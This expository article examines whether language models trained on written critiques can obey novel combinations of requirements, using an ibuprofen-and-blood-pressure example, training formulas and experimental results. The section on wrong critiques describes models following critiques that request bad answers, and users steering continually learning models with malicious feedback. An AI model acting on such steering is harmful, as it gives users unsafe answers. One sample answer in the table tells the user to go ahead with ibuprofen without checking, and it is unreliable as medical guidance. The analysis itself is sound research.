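# Can language models reliably obey new combinations of behavioural critiques?

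## The question and the terms it turns on

Developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude put much work into shaping the models' replies, including their length, how careful they are and whether they express doubt. One way to do this is to train a model on critiques, which are free-text comments on what is good or bad about a response, such as "correct but too long". After training on many responses and their critiques, the model can take a critique as a target. If "concise and correct" comes before a request, the model should write an answer that would earn that critique. It is less clear what happens when the target combines requirements that never appeared together in a training critique.

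Suppose a user writes that they take tablets for high blood pressure and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The company running the model wants a concise, cautious and candid answer. Here, concise means at most 50 words, cautious means telling the user to consult a pharmacist or doctor before the first dose, and candid means naming the danger and saying how common harm is.

The NHS, Britain's public health service, asks people on blood pressure medicines to tell a doctor before they start ibuprofen, in its guide *Cautions with other medicines*. Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, a New Zealand patient guide, explains that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys of someone who already takes a diuretic (water tablet) along with an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker, two common kinds of blood pressure tablet. Only a minority of patients develop clinically significant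 kidney damage, according to the review *Toward Personalized NSAID Therapy in Osteoarthritis*. Here are four answers a model might give.

| Answer | Concise | Cautious | Candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check with a pharmacist before you take it. With some blood pressure tablets, ibuprofen can damage the kidneys, above all if you also take a water tablet. Most people come to no harm, but I can't tell your risk without knowing which tablets you take." | yes | yes | yes |
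| "Please speak to a pharmacist or doctor first. Ibuprofen is one of the anti-inflammatory painkillers. If you take an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker together with a diuretic, adding ibuprofen can damage your kidneys. Beta blockers and calcium channel blockers may carry less risk, though you should still take care. Most people have no trouble, but a few suffer serious harm. If your doctor agrees, take the smallest dose that works, for as few days as you can." | no | yes | yes |
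| "Yes, go ahead. Ibuprofen can damage the kidneys of people on some blood pressure tablets, but most people have no trouble with it." | yes | no | yes |
| "It's best to be careful with ibuprofen. Please ask your pharmacist or doctor before you take any." | yes | yes | no |

Human judges would not always agree on the entries. In a training dialogue from CHSS's *Heart Education Awareness Resource and Training through eLearning (HEARTe)*, a customer on blood pressure tablets asks for ibuprofen, and the pharmacist refuses because it might raise her blood pressure and suggests paracetamol. That reply is concise and errs on the safe side. It is harder to say whether it is candid, because it doesn't mention the risk to the kidneys, and the reason it gives may be the weaker of the two. *The Effects of Pain and Analgesic Medications on Blood Pressure* cites a meta-analysis that found a negligible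 rise from ibuprofen, compared with 3.3 mmHg for this class of painkillers as a whole. Each requirement therefore needs a pass-or-fail test before anyone can count successes, as the 50-word limit provides for length.

### Models, training and critiques

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole response o to a request x, written π(o | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a model trained only to predict the next token. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues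 with fragments of web text about the governor of Florida and the rights of plant breeders.

Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make responses like the examples more likely. Tülu 3 405B, which went through fine-tuning and related training, answers the same opening in two sentences and stops.

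A scalar reward is a single number representing how good a response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Lambert's book is named after, a second model learns to assign this number by training on people's choices between pairs of responses. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high rewards.

Conditioning means putting a text c before the request x so that the answer o depends on both, which changes π(o | x) to π(o | x, c). It changes no parameters at the time of use. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained a model on toxicity labels, then put the word "Nontoxic" before a prompt to get less toxic text.

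An instruction comes before a response and asks for something, whereas a critique comes after the response and describes it, including its faults. A reviewer may well call a response "concise but reckless", though hardly anyone would request one like that. After training, however, the user puts a critique before the question as an instruction. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced the feedback-conditional policy in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, note that feedback depends on the response during training, but the user sets it freely at test time. So "concise, cautious and candid" in front of the ibuprofen question works as an instruction, even though it is worded like a review.

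Votes and scores carry less information than written critiques. A preference vote records only which of two responses somebody liked better, which is one bit. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that text can locate an error, name a broken constraint or propose a fix, and still takes less work than writing a full model answer. A score reduces the judgement of a single response to a number. Luo and colleagues give the example of two critiques, one calling a response redundant but correct and the other calling a response compact but full of typos, which might both become 0.8. Similarly, a grader who awards one point per requirement gives two out of three to the long ibuprofen answer, the reckless one and the evasive one, and the number does not show which fault to fix. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*,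 a survey of the field by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), arranges training methods from those that keep the whole critique to those that reduce a judgement to one scalar.

### What counts as new, and what counts as obeying

A requirement is one demand on behaviour, such as "be concise". A conjunction is two or more requirements that a single response must meet. A novel combination is a conjunction whose requirements each appear in the training data, but never all together. Requirements appear together if, in at least one training critique, a single response is credited with all of them.

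The dialogue experiments of Abadal Lloret and colleagues supply a small real case. Their feedback came as four labels: "Harmless and very helpful", "Harmless and helpful", "Harmless and not helpful", and "Harmful". The first label is a conjunction, but it was in the training data, so it is not novel. "Harmful and very helpful" would be novel, since both parts occur among the labels and never in the same one. (Nobody would want it, which does not matter for the definition.)

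A looser definition of "new" would change the answer to the title question. If it meant new wording, almost every free-text critique would qualify, and a model could pass easily by treating "brief and accurate" like "concise and correct". The definition also covers only the critique training, not the far larger body of text from which the model first learned language. That text surely contains plenty of concise, cautious and candid medical advice, so if it counted, few combinations of ordinary virtues would be new to any model.

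"Obey" needs the same care. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives formulas for two ways of counting. Take m responses, each subject to k requirements, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if response i meets requirement j and 0 if it does not. Then:

per-requirement rate = (1/mk) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

joint rate = (1/m) · Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ · sᵢ₂ · … · sᵢₖ)

The per-requirement rate is the share of individual requirements that the responses meet. The joint rate is the share of responses that meet every requirement, so a single miss rules a response out. In the table of ibuprofen answers, nine of the twelve boxes are marked yes, which gives a per-requirement rate of 75%. Only one of the four answers meets every requirement, so the joint rate is 25%. Whether the model mostly obeys the critique therefore depends on which rate is used.

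The per-requirement rate also does not determine the joint rate. If all three failures had been in a single answer, the per-requirement rate would still be 75%, but the joint rate would be 75% too. In general, with k requirements and a per-requirement rate of p, the joint rate can be anywhere from 1 − k(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, to p.

Vasileva measured both rates in fifteen models, using requests with one to twelve requirements each. The requirements came from 36 kinds that a program can check, such as a word count or a forbidden letter. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, had a per-requirement rate of 79.8% and a joint rate of 64.2%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rates were 46.4% and 12.4%. The choice of rate can also change how models rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro came eleventh by the per-requirement rate but third by the joint rate, because its failures tended to occur in the same responses. The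 study used plain instructions with no critique training, so it doesn't test whether models can obey new combinations of critiques.

A model counts as reliable if its joint rate has been shown, with stated confidence, to stay above a set level over a stated range of requests. A good joint rate on one test is not enough. A claim of reliability therefore has to specify the level, the confidence and the range, for instance "at least 95%, with 99% confidence, over adults' questions about painkillers sold in supermarkets".

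*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures reliability across closely related prompts with reliable@k, which is 1 if the model passes all k prompts in a set and 0 otherwise. (An older measure, pass^k, repeats the identical prompt k times, so it captures chance variation between runs but not sensitivity to wording.) On IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with checkable demands on format, GPT-5 passed 95.9%. When it had to pass ten variants of each prompt, some reworded and some slightly altered, its score fell to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. GPT-5 was still the most reliable of the 46 models tested. In a pilot run with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. By this standard, the one clean answer in the ibuprofen table is weak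 evidence of reliability until the model does as well with a user who writes "Nurofen", or who mentions the water tablet only in passing.

### Why most combinations have to be new

There are too many combinations of requirements for a developer to cover them all in training. Twenty requirements, a modest list for a commercial assistant, form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 / 6) and 1,048,555 sets of two or more (2²⁰ − 20 − 1).

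A critique that credits a response with five qualities also covers every smaller set of those qualities. A full critique names about five. For example, a sample from Luo and colleagues calls a response accurate, clear, concise, coherent and correct. Covering every possible set of five would take at least 15,504 such training critiques, which would also cover all the smaller sets. That would still leave 1,026,876 sets of six or more, 98% of the total, uncovered.

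Many of those sets are useless or impossible, but removing them still leaves too many for the plan to work. Vasileva's 36 kinds of requirement yield about 1.25 billion sets of twelve. Her compatibility check rejects about 98% of them, which leaves about 24 million, while her whole benchmark has 4,527 requests.

Most requests may still use a few popular combinations that are not new in this sense. Users often ask for answers that are both short and correct, for example. But they also ask for rare combinations, which a developer cannot list in advance.

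### The case for a yes

Luo and colleagues suggest, by analogy with image generators, that a model could still handle new combinations of critiques. A generator trained on captions such as "a banana and an apple on the table" and "a man surfing on an ocean wave" can draw a banana surfing on the ocean, though no caption described one. A language model's existing knowledge of how words combine might let it merge mixed critiques in the same way. Tayal and colleagues, more cautiously, list goals that combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways as an open challenge for language-guided agents.

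Spelled out, the argument for a yes has five premises, and it needs all of them.

1. The model obeys each requirement alone. Asked only to be concise about ibuprofen, it stays under 50 words; asked only to be cautious, it sends the user to a pharmacist; asked only to be candid, it mentions the kidneys and says how common harm is.

2. What the model learned of each requirement carries over to new combinations. Perhaps the training critiques joined "concise" only with "correct", and "cautious" only with "polite". Each word must keep its effect when the two stand side by side for the first time.

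3. The behaviours can vary independently. The model can shorten the answer without losing the warning, and strengthen the warning without turning vague about the risk.

4. The joint rate stays high as the number of requirements grows. This premise concerns load, the number of requirements imposed at once, and load is separate from novelty. Twelve requirements that training always joined are a heavy load with nothing new in it, while a pair that training never joined is new and light.

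5. One response can meet all the requirements together. For the ibuprofen question the first answer in the table settles the matter in 45 words, but no model can write a text that avoids the letter "e" and includes the word "telephone".

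## How a model is trained to obey critiques

The argument that models can reliably obey new combinations of critiques rests first on the premise that a model obeys each critique on its own. The feedback-conditional policy (FCP) is the most direct attempt to build such a model. It is trained on texts that each have a judgement of the text placed in front, and it learns to predict the text from the judgement.

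Luo and colleagues build an FCP in three steps:

1. A reference policy, which is the model as it stands before critique training, writes responses to a set of requests.
2. A critic, human or machine, reads each response and writes a critique of it.
3. Training adjusts the model so that, given the request and the critique, it becomes more likely to write the response that drew the critique.

Bad responses stay in the training data, paired with critiques that describe them. For example, the model learns what "correct but too long" means from rambling answers paired with that critique.

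### The formula

If the training succeeded completely, the model would follow this formula:

π_θ(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p_env(c | x, o)

In this formula, x is the request, o is a response and c is a critique. On the left, π_θ(o | x, c) is the probability that the trained model, with parameters θ, writes o when c comes before the request. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, π_ref(o | x) is the probability that the reference policy writes o, and p_env(c | x, o) is the probability that the critic writes c after reading o ("env" is short for "environment", the reinforcement learning term for whatever reacts to the model). Dividing each product by the sum of the products over all possible responses gives probabilities. This is Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the critique as the evidence.

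Invented figures for the four ibuprofen answers illustrate the formula. Suppose the critic sometimes writes the single word "Concise", and a user puts this word before the question.

| Answer | Reference policy writes it | Critic then writes "Concise" | Product | Share after "Concise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, cautious and candid | 10% | 40% | 4% | 33% |
| Long | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reckless | 20% | 30% | 6% | 50% |
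| Evasive | 10% | 20% | 2% | 17% |

The model no longer gives the long answer, so it obeys the critique every time. But half of its answers are now reckless, up from a fifth, because half of the reference policy's short answers were reckless. The formula enforces only what is in the critique, and other traits appear as often as they did among the reference policy's answers that obeyed it.

### Why ordinary supervised training is enough

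A model can't generate text from the formula directly, because it writes one token at a time and the critic can react only to a finished response. Luo and colleagues therefore train a model to approximate the distribution that the formula defines, written P(o | x, c).

The usual measure of the mismatch between two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₒ P(o) · log [P(o) / Q(o)]

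The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and its value depends on which of them comes first. Researchers call it the reverse KL divergence when the trained model comes first. Minimising the reverse KL divergence amounts to reinforcement learning with log p_env(c | x, o) as the reward, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Computing this reward requires the probability that the critic would write exactly this critique, which nobody knows because people can't supply probabilities for the critiques they write.

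The forward KL divergence puts the target P first, and it splits into two sums:

KL(P ‖ π_θ) = Σₒ P(o | x, c) · log P(o | x, c) − Σₒ P(o | x, c) · log π_θ(o | x, c)

The left-hand sum does not contain θ, so training cannot change it. All that remains is to make the right-hand sum as large as possible, which means giving high probability to responses drawn from P. Drawing from P looks just as hard as before. But if the critiques also come in their natural proportions, then drawing a critique and afterwards a response that fits it gives the same pairs, equally often, as drawing a response from the reference policy and afterwards a critique of it. Those are the pairs that the developer has already collected. The objective becomes:

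maximise the average of log π_θ(o | x, c) over the collected triples (x, o, c)

This is maximum likelihood, the same next-token training that fine-tuning uses, with the critique as extra text at the front. It needs no reward, and nobody has to sort the critiques into good and bad. (The derivation settles the model's behaviour only for critiques that can occur in the data.)

### The online stage

The offline stage can train the model only on responses that the reference policy writes, and a weak model seldom writes excellent ones. Luo and colleagues therefore add an online stage. They draw a positive critique from a pool, put it before a request and let the current model respond. The critic then writes a new critique of the response, and the model trains on the response paired with that new critique.

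Replacing the critique matters when the model fails to follow it. Suppose the positive critique was "correct and clear" and the model wrote a clear answer that was wrong. Training on the original pair would teach the model that such answers count as correct. With the new critique, "clear but incorrect", the answer becomes an accurate example of what the critique describes. Over many rounds, the model trains on better responses than the reference policy produced, each paired with an accurate critique.

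### The mathematics experiment

Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. The training problems came from Big-Math, which contains 251,000. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and the team kept one right and one wrong response whenever it had produced both. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, critiqued each response with a casual reaction in the voice of an ordinary user, a reviewer's summary of one to three sentences and a score from 0 to 10. The summary had to describe the response in general terms, without locating any error.

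The main baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. It samples several responses to a problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GPT-5-nano provided the scores. Another baseline, rejection fine-tuning, trains only on the correct responses. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks, as well as results on IFEval, the test of checkable formatting requirements.

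| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0% | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 30.4% | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| FCP, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% | 38.6% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% | 38.5% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% | 38.8% |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% | 39.0% |

FCP and GRPO are effectively tied in mathematics. FCP's 0.3-point lead depends on the training schedule, since it scored 38.7% with four updates per batch of new responses but 35.3% with the default of one. It was ahead on Minerva (45.8% to 42.3%) and behind on the 2025 AIME (7.5% to 13.3%). With casual reactions in place of the reviewer's summaries, the default run fell to 32.8%, still well above the base model. Reversing the direction of prediction had a much larger effect. Critique fine-tuning, which trains a model to write the critique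 when it sees the response, brought the average down to 9.1% on the same kind of feedback.

The 39.0% score on IFEval is weak evidence that the model obeys critiques. Each prompt in that test carried a positive critique drawn at random from the mathematics pool, so the score mostly reflects how well the model met the demands in the prompts, rather than the critiques. It is also only 2.2 points above the base model's score.

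Luo and colleagues describe the method as free of verifiers, scalar conversion and data filtering, but their experiment did not fully fit that description. The critic saw the correct final answer to each problem, and the team used correctness to select the offline responses and the scores to build the pool of positive critiques. The result is good evidence that critiques can replace a reward inside the training step. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so for requirements such as "candid", which have no answer key to show the critic.

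### Obedience to single critiques

Luo and colleagues ran a more direct test on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They put one of four critiques before each problem and measured what changed. They also gave the same critiques to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model, with a note that its answer should fit the critique.

| Critique before the problem | FCP accuracy | FCP answers with code | FCP average length | Instruct accuracy |
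|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear, concise, correct | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 | 76.2% |
| Incoherent, incomplete, unclear | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 | 77.4% |
| Correct and readable, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 | 77.5% |
| Correct and clear, slightly verbose, superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 | 76.6% |

The instruction-tuned model hardly reacted to the critiques, and it never wrote code. The FCP's accuracy, however, dropped by 51 points when the critique described a bad answer, to far below the base model's 63.8%, so it had clearly learned to use the critique. It still reached 68.5% under praise, which answers the worry that training on bad responses might make the good ones worse.

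However, the critiques control the model's behaviour only loosely. About a quarter of the answers contained no code even when the critique mentioned it. Accuracy under that critique was 14.6 points lower than under pure praise, although both critiques described the answer as correct. Some behaviours also changed when the critique didn't mention them. Under the negative critique, answers became more than twice as long and over half contained code, presumably because the reference policy's incoherent answers tended to be long and contain code. The same effect appears in the ibuprofen figures, where "concise" also made the answers more reckless.

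The premise therefore holds in a weak form, in that a critique reliably pushes the model's behaviour in the direction it describes. This is a weaker result than a high pass rate for each requirement. The test covered one wording per condition, on one subject, with one small model, and each of the four critiques already combined several requirements. No one measured how often this model was concise when asked only to be concise. Its accuracy under praise was close to the 68.7% it scored on MATH500 after the offline stage, while the finished model scored 76.5%. This suggests the test came before the online stage, which may have strengthened or weakened the critiques' control over the model's behaviour.

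### Why "concise" made training unstable

Length, one of the requirements in the ibuprofen example, caused problems in the online stage. When the pool of positive critiques included ones about length, such as praise for conciseness, the model's responses kept shrinking and the training loss became erratic. After the team removed those critiques, responses grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO. Luo and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which short responses earn praise for conciseness and training on them makes later responses even shorter.

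The formula shows how such a loop could arise. Take the simplest case, in which every round uses the same critique c. Each round then multiplies the model's probabilities by the critic's reaction once more, so after t online rounds:

π_t(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p_env(c | x, o)^(t+1)

Suppose the critic calls a 50-word answer concise nine times out of ten and a 100-word answer concise five times out of ten. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the shorter answer by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so ten rounds multiply them by 357. If the critic is slightly more likely to call a 25-word answer concise, that answer will eventually replace the 50-word one. Training on "correct" doesn't cause this kind of drift, because a critic with the answer key approves nearly all right answers and almost no wrong ones. Once the wrong answers are gone, further rounds have little effect.

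Real training mixes many critiques, which would weaken the effect. Still, defining a critique by a fixed limit seems safer than treating it as a matter of degree. If "concise" means at most 50 words, answers of 20 and 45 words pass equally well and the model gains nothing by cutting further. Luo and colleagues' remedy has a drawback for anyone who wants brevity on request, because the model no longer practises it during the online stage.

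### Before and after FCP

Earlier methods also conditioned models on judgements, but simpler ones than FCP uses. To reduce faults such as toxicity, Korbak and colleagues in 2023 used labels that marked text as good or bad during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Chain of Hindsight, from the same year, trained models on pairs of answers with short phrases that marked one as better. NVIDIA's SteerLM used numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and humour, which the user could then set. In 2024 ALT, a method by Abadal Lloret and colleagues, used short written labels. FCP uses whole critiques in the critic's own words.

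In related work, the model learns from a corrected answer. Tayal and colleagues describe feedback-conditioned training in general this way, as training on a request, a critique and a revised response. That description doesn't fit FCP, which trains on the original response that received the critique, including its faults.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor so far and extends the idea to every stage of training. A judge model rated documents for qualities such as accuracy and writing style and wrote a critique of one or two sentences for each. The researchers put each critique in front of its document and trained a model on both. At test time the model received a critique describing high-quality work in the relevant field. Across eight benchmarks, a model with 7.5 billion parameters averaged 55.7% with critiques and 53.1% with plain quality labels.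 A model without this training averaged 49.6%, even though it could use the same critiques as prompts.

The gains were uneven. On MATH, the critique-trained model scored 46.5%, slightly below the 48.7% of ordinary training. In a separate comparison with quality labels, the trained model did about as well as an ordinary one when the label was missing, so the benefit depended on having the label in front. Cui and colleagues have shown that conditioning works at a much larger scale than in the FCP experiment. But their test critiques all asked for good work, and their benchmarks measured whether the work was good, so a model could do well on them without being able to tell "concise" from "cautious".

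### Critiques as goals and critiques as states

Much of the other work in 2026 uses critiques only during training, because users want a good answer at the first attempt, when there is nothing to criticise yet.

Song and colleagues proposed two ways to train a model with critiques. In self-distillation, the model answers, receives a critique and tries again. Training then makes the improved second answer more likely when the model sees only the original request. In feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict the critique, which gives it practice in spotting its own mistakes. They tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B with logic puzzles about who is lying. The model solved 37.3% at the first attempt when trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, compared with 80.2% with self-distillation and 88.0% with feedback modelling. Letting the model see critiques and revise its answers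 during GRPO training did not help (35.2%), because it learned to use the critiques but not to manage without them. Gains in mathematics were smaller, with the MATH500 score rising from 52.6% to 54.8% with self-distillation and 56.7% with feedback modelling.

A variant by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, needs no second answer. The model writes a response y and receives feedback f, such as an error message from a program. The same model then goes back over y with f in view, and each token gets a score:

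A_t = log [π_θ(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)]

The numerator is the probability the model gives the token y_t, given the preceding tokens and the feedback. The denominator is the same probability without the feedback. In one example, the model had written a function to list the numbers up to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n". The scores were negative at the few tokens that set the end of the range, and training made those tokens less likely. On 131 programming contest problems, this method reached 48.8% with Qwen3-8B, against 41.2% for GRPO. The method relies on the model's ability to understand feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

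These experiments mostly concern tasks with right answers. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks such as role play and negotiation, where a judge model comments on several aspects of a response at once. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.726 over ten benchmarks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO. It gained most in imitating a particular person's style and did slightly worse than GRPO in playing literary characters. Written critiques can evidently help on tasks without right answers, at least when a model judges the results.

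Hübotter and colleagues say that an FCP treats feedback as a goal, while their method treats it as a state, meaning information about where the attempt has led. Suppose the long ibuprofen answer receives the critique "too long". An FCP treats the critique as a target that the answer hit, so the model learns to write such an answer when someone asks for "too long". Their method treats the critique as a sign that the answer wasn't good enough, so the model learns to be briefer next time without anyone asking.

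Only the goal version lets users give the model a critique at the time of use. A model trained the other way may behave better, but a user who wants an unusual combination of critiques has to fall back on ordinary instructions. Its successes are therefore no evidence that models obey critiques one at a time, let alone together.

One experiment of this kind does involve several requirements. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) used the same scoring method, with a user's next message as the feedback. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on simulated users, introducing three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. But the researchers scored each preference separately, which corresponds to a per-requirement rate, so how often one answer satisfied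 all three is unknown.

### Critiques that don't apply

A model can also apply a critique too widely. Stephan and colleagues described this problem in 2024 in *RLVF*, short for reinforcement learning from verbal feedback. When a model's prompt includes a user's comment not to use emojis in emails to their boss, the model tends to drop emojis elsewhere too. To prevent this, the researchers generated requests where the comment applies and requests where it doesn't, then trained the model to change its answers only where the comment applies.

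FCP training has no such contrasting examples. Every critique in the data comments on the response beside it, so the data never includes a critique that the model should ignore. This will probably cause problems if a company puts "concise, cautious and candid" before every request. A question about the capital of Peru doesn't need a warning as the question about ibuprofen does, but the model may well add one anyway.

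Later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues is partly reassuring. They examined what happens when a user's next message is unrelated to the previous answer, such as a request for 27 × 4 after receiving a draft email. The token scores stayed close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from the unrelated message. Training on 14,000 unfiltered conversations also did little damage. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 83.9% to 84.5% on IFEval and fell from 14.0% to 13.4% on a set of hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding.

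The near-zero scores deal with feedback that was irrelevant from the start, whereas the emoji problem involves feedback that was right in one context and then spreads to others. In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a work email in a more formal tone, and the scores penalise words like "Hey". The researchers expect the model to write later work emails more formally. But the near-zero scores don't show whether it would also become stiff in a birthday message, which is what Stephan and colleagues were asking.

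### Critiques that are wrong

Tayal and colleagues warn that models conditioned on critiques may follow even false or harmful ones. An FCP can do this in two places.

If the critic makes mistakes during training, the model learns the wrong meaning of a word. Suppose the reference policy answers 30% of questions correctly, and the critic writes "correct" about 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. By the formula, a model that has learned perfectly will be right only about 80% of the time when the user asks for "correct", since 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.07) ≈ 0.80. Luo and colleagues require only that feedback be non-deceptive, and in their experiment the answer key limited the critic's errors about final answers. A critic judging whether medical advice is candid has no answer key, and may easily mistake a confident tone for candour. The model would then learn to sound confident, and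 a test that used the same critic would count this as obedience.

The danger in use is that the model will also obey critiques that describe bad answers, as it was trained to. The fall to 17.1% on MATH500 was a success for the training method, because the critique described a bad answer and the model gave one. If the training worked, a user who writes "concise but reckless" before the ibuprofen question would get a concise and reckless answer. The formula does not distinguish virtues from faults, so any limit on which critiques the model accepts has to come from outside the formula.

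Methods that treat feedback as a state close off that route, because their users have no critique to set, but users can still change the model through their feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself tell well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. A bad critique given to an FCP spoils only one answer, whereas a stream of bad feedback to a model that keeps learning from its users changes its parameters, and so affects the answers everyone else gets.

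## What the training guarantees for an unseen combination

The second premise in the case for yes is that each requirement keeps its effect in a new combination. The formula for an ideal FCP could support this premise only if it covers combinations that never occurred in training.

### Where the formula applies

Luo and colleagues state that a perfectly trained FCP follows the formula on the "support" of the critiques, meaning every critique that might be given to some response the reference policy can write for the request. The training objective does not constrain the model's behaviour after any other critique.

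A language model acting as critic gives almost any sentence some tiny probability, so the support, taken literally, would nearly always include "concise and cautious". But a developer trains on a finite set of critiques. Luo and colleagues' offline stage had at most 502,000, two for each problem. If the critic wrote a certain combination once in a million critiques, a set of that size would contain no example of it about 60% of the time, even though the combination is in the support.

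Two models could both write short answers after "concise" and careful answers after "cautious", but differ after "concise and cautious", where one writes short, careful answers and the other follows only the first word. If no training critique contains both words, the two models fit the training data equally well. Whatever makes a real network follow both words then has to come from somewhere else, such as the network's structure or what it learned before critique training.

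That earlier learning may help a good deal. The reference policy already encodes some of the meaning of "concise and cautious", and Hübotter and colleagues point out that language models can often use feedback in their context without further training. But the instruction-tuned Qwen model handled English just as well and hardly reacted to critiques on MATH500. Without a guarantee from training, only experiments can show whether a model will reliably obey an unseen combination.

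Luo and colleagues' experiments don't test unseen combinations of critiques, because the critiques in their tests all came from the training data. In one variation, they gave each response to a problem its own random critique instead of the default of one critique for all responses, and accuracy fell from 35.3% to 34.1%. This changed only how the critiques were distributed. None of the reported conditions used a combination of critiques that had been held out of training.

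Luo and colleagues note that the ideal model stays the same if critiques occur in different proportions, as long as they occur. So a developer could show the model the few examples of a rare combination, such as "concise and cautious", more often without changing the ideal model. This doesn't help with a combination that has no examples.

### The right answer for a new pair

The formula does imply what a model should do with a new pair of critiques, given one assumption. Suppose the critic makes one remark about length, c₁, and another about caution, c₂. Assume that the remarks are independent given the response, so that for any particular response, learning that the critic made one remark does not change the probability of the other. The formula for the pair is then:

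π(o | x, c₁, c₂) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p_env(c₁ | x, o) · p_env(c₂ | x, o)

The formula for a single critique can be rearranged to give p_env(c₁ | x, o) ∝ π(o | x, c₁) / π_ref(o | x), and likewise for c₂. Substituting both gives:

π(o | x, c₁, c₂) ∝ π(o | x, c₁) · π(o | x, c₂) / π_ref(o | x)

Each factor in the numerator contains the reference policy, which should count only once. With k critiques, the numerator has k factors, so the divisor is π_ref(o | x)^(k − 1).

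The right behaviour for a pair of critiques is a product determined by the model's behaviour after each critique alone and the reference policy. But nothing forces a trained network to compute this product. The network takes both critiques as one text and predicts the next token directly, and the training loss never compares that prediction with the product.

A developer could approximate the product outside the network by running the model once with each critique and once with neither, then combining the three sets of next-token probabilities. This is only an approximation because the formula applies to whole responses. For example, an opening that lists every risky blood pressure tablet might look reasonable for a cautious answer and acceptable for a concise one, but the full list would use up the 50 words.

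The independence assumption is about the critic's remarks on one fixed response, so it can hold even if concise answers are seldom cautious. It fails when one remark affects the other. A critic with room for three sentences may use them all on length and never mention caution. A critic who likes an answer may praise everything about it. Words can also change meaning in combination, as when "concise" means 30 words for a plain answer but 60 for one that needs a warning. Luo and colleagues' critic covered several qualities in a single short summary, so all three problems could arise there.

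### Exact conditioning can still miss the target

A model that follows the formula exactly may still disobey often. In the invented example below, the reference policy usually writes answers that are concise or cautious, but seldom both. The critic labels each trait correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and the user asks for "concise and cautious".

| Answer | Reference policy writes it | Critic credits both traits | Product | Share after "concise and cautious" | Share with a 99% accurate critic |
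|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise but careless | 50% | 9% | 4.5% | 37% | 9% |
| Long but cautious | 40% | 9% | 3.6% | 30% | 7% |
| Concise and cautious | 5% | 81% | 4.05% | 33% | 85% |
| Neither | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | under 1% | under 1% |

Only a third of the answers have both traits, even though the same model does well on each critique alone, with 92% of its answers concise after "concise" and 88% cautious after "cautious". This happens because the reference policy writes 18 answers with exactly one of the traits for every answer with both. The critic wrongly labels only 9% of those one-trait answers as having both, but these errors still outnumber the right answers. For 95% of answers to have both traits, the critic would have to be right about each trait roughly 99.7% of the time.

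The independence assumption matters here too. If the critic is still 90% accurate on each trait but its errors can be linked in any way, the formula can give anything from about 30% to 100%. It gives 100% if the critic credits both traits only when both are present. Such a critic could still make many mistakes about single traits, and the product formula, which uses only the single traits, would still predict 33%.

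Online training could also fix the problem. If the developer used "concise and cautious" as the target critique, the share of correct answers would rise to 82% after one round and 98% after two. But the combination would then be part of the training, so this doesn't help with combinations that nobody anticipated.

### How well image generators combine concepts

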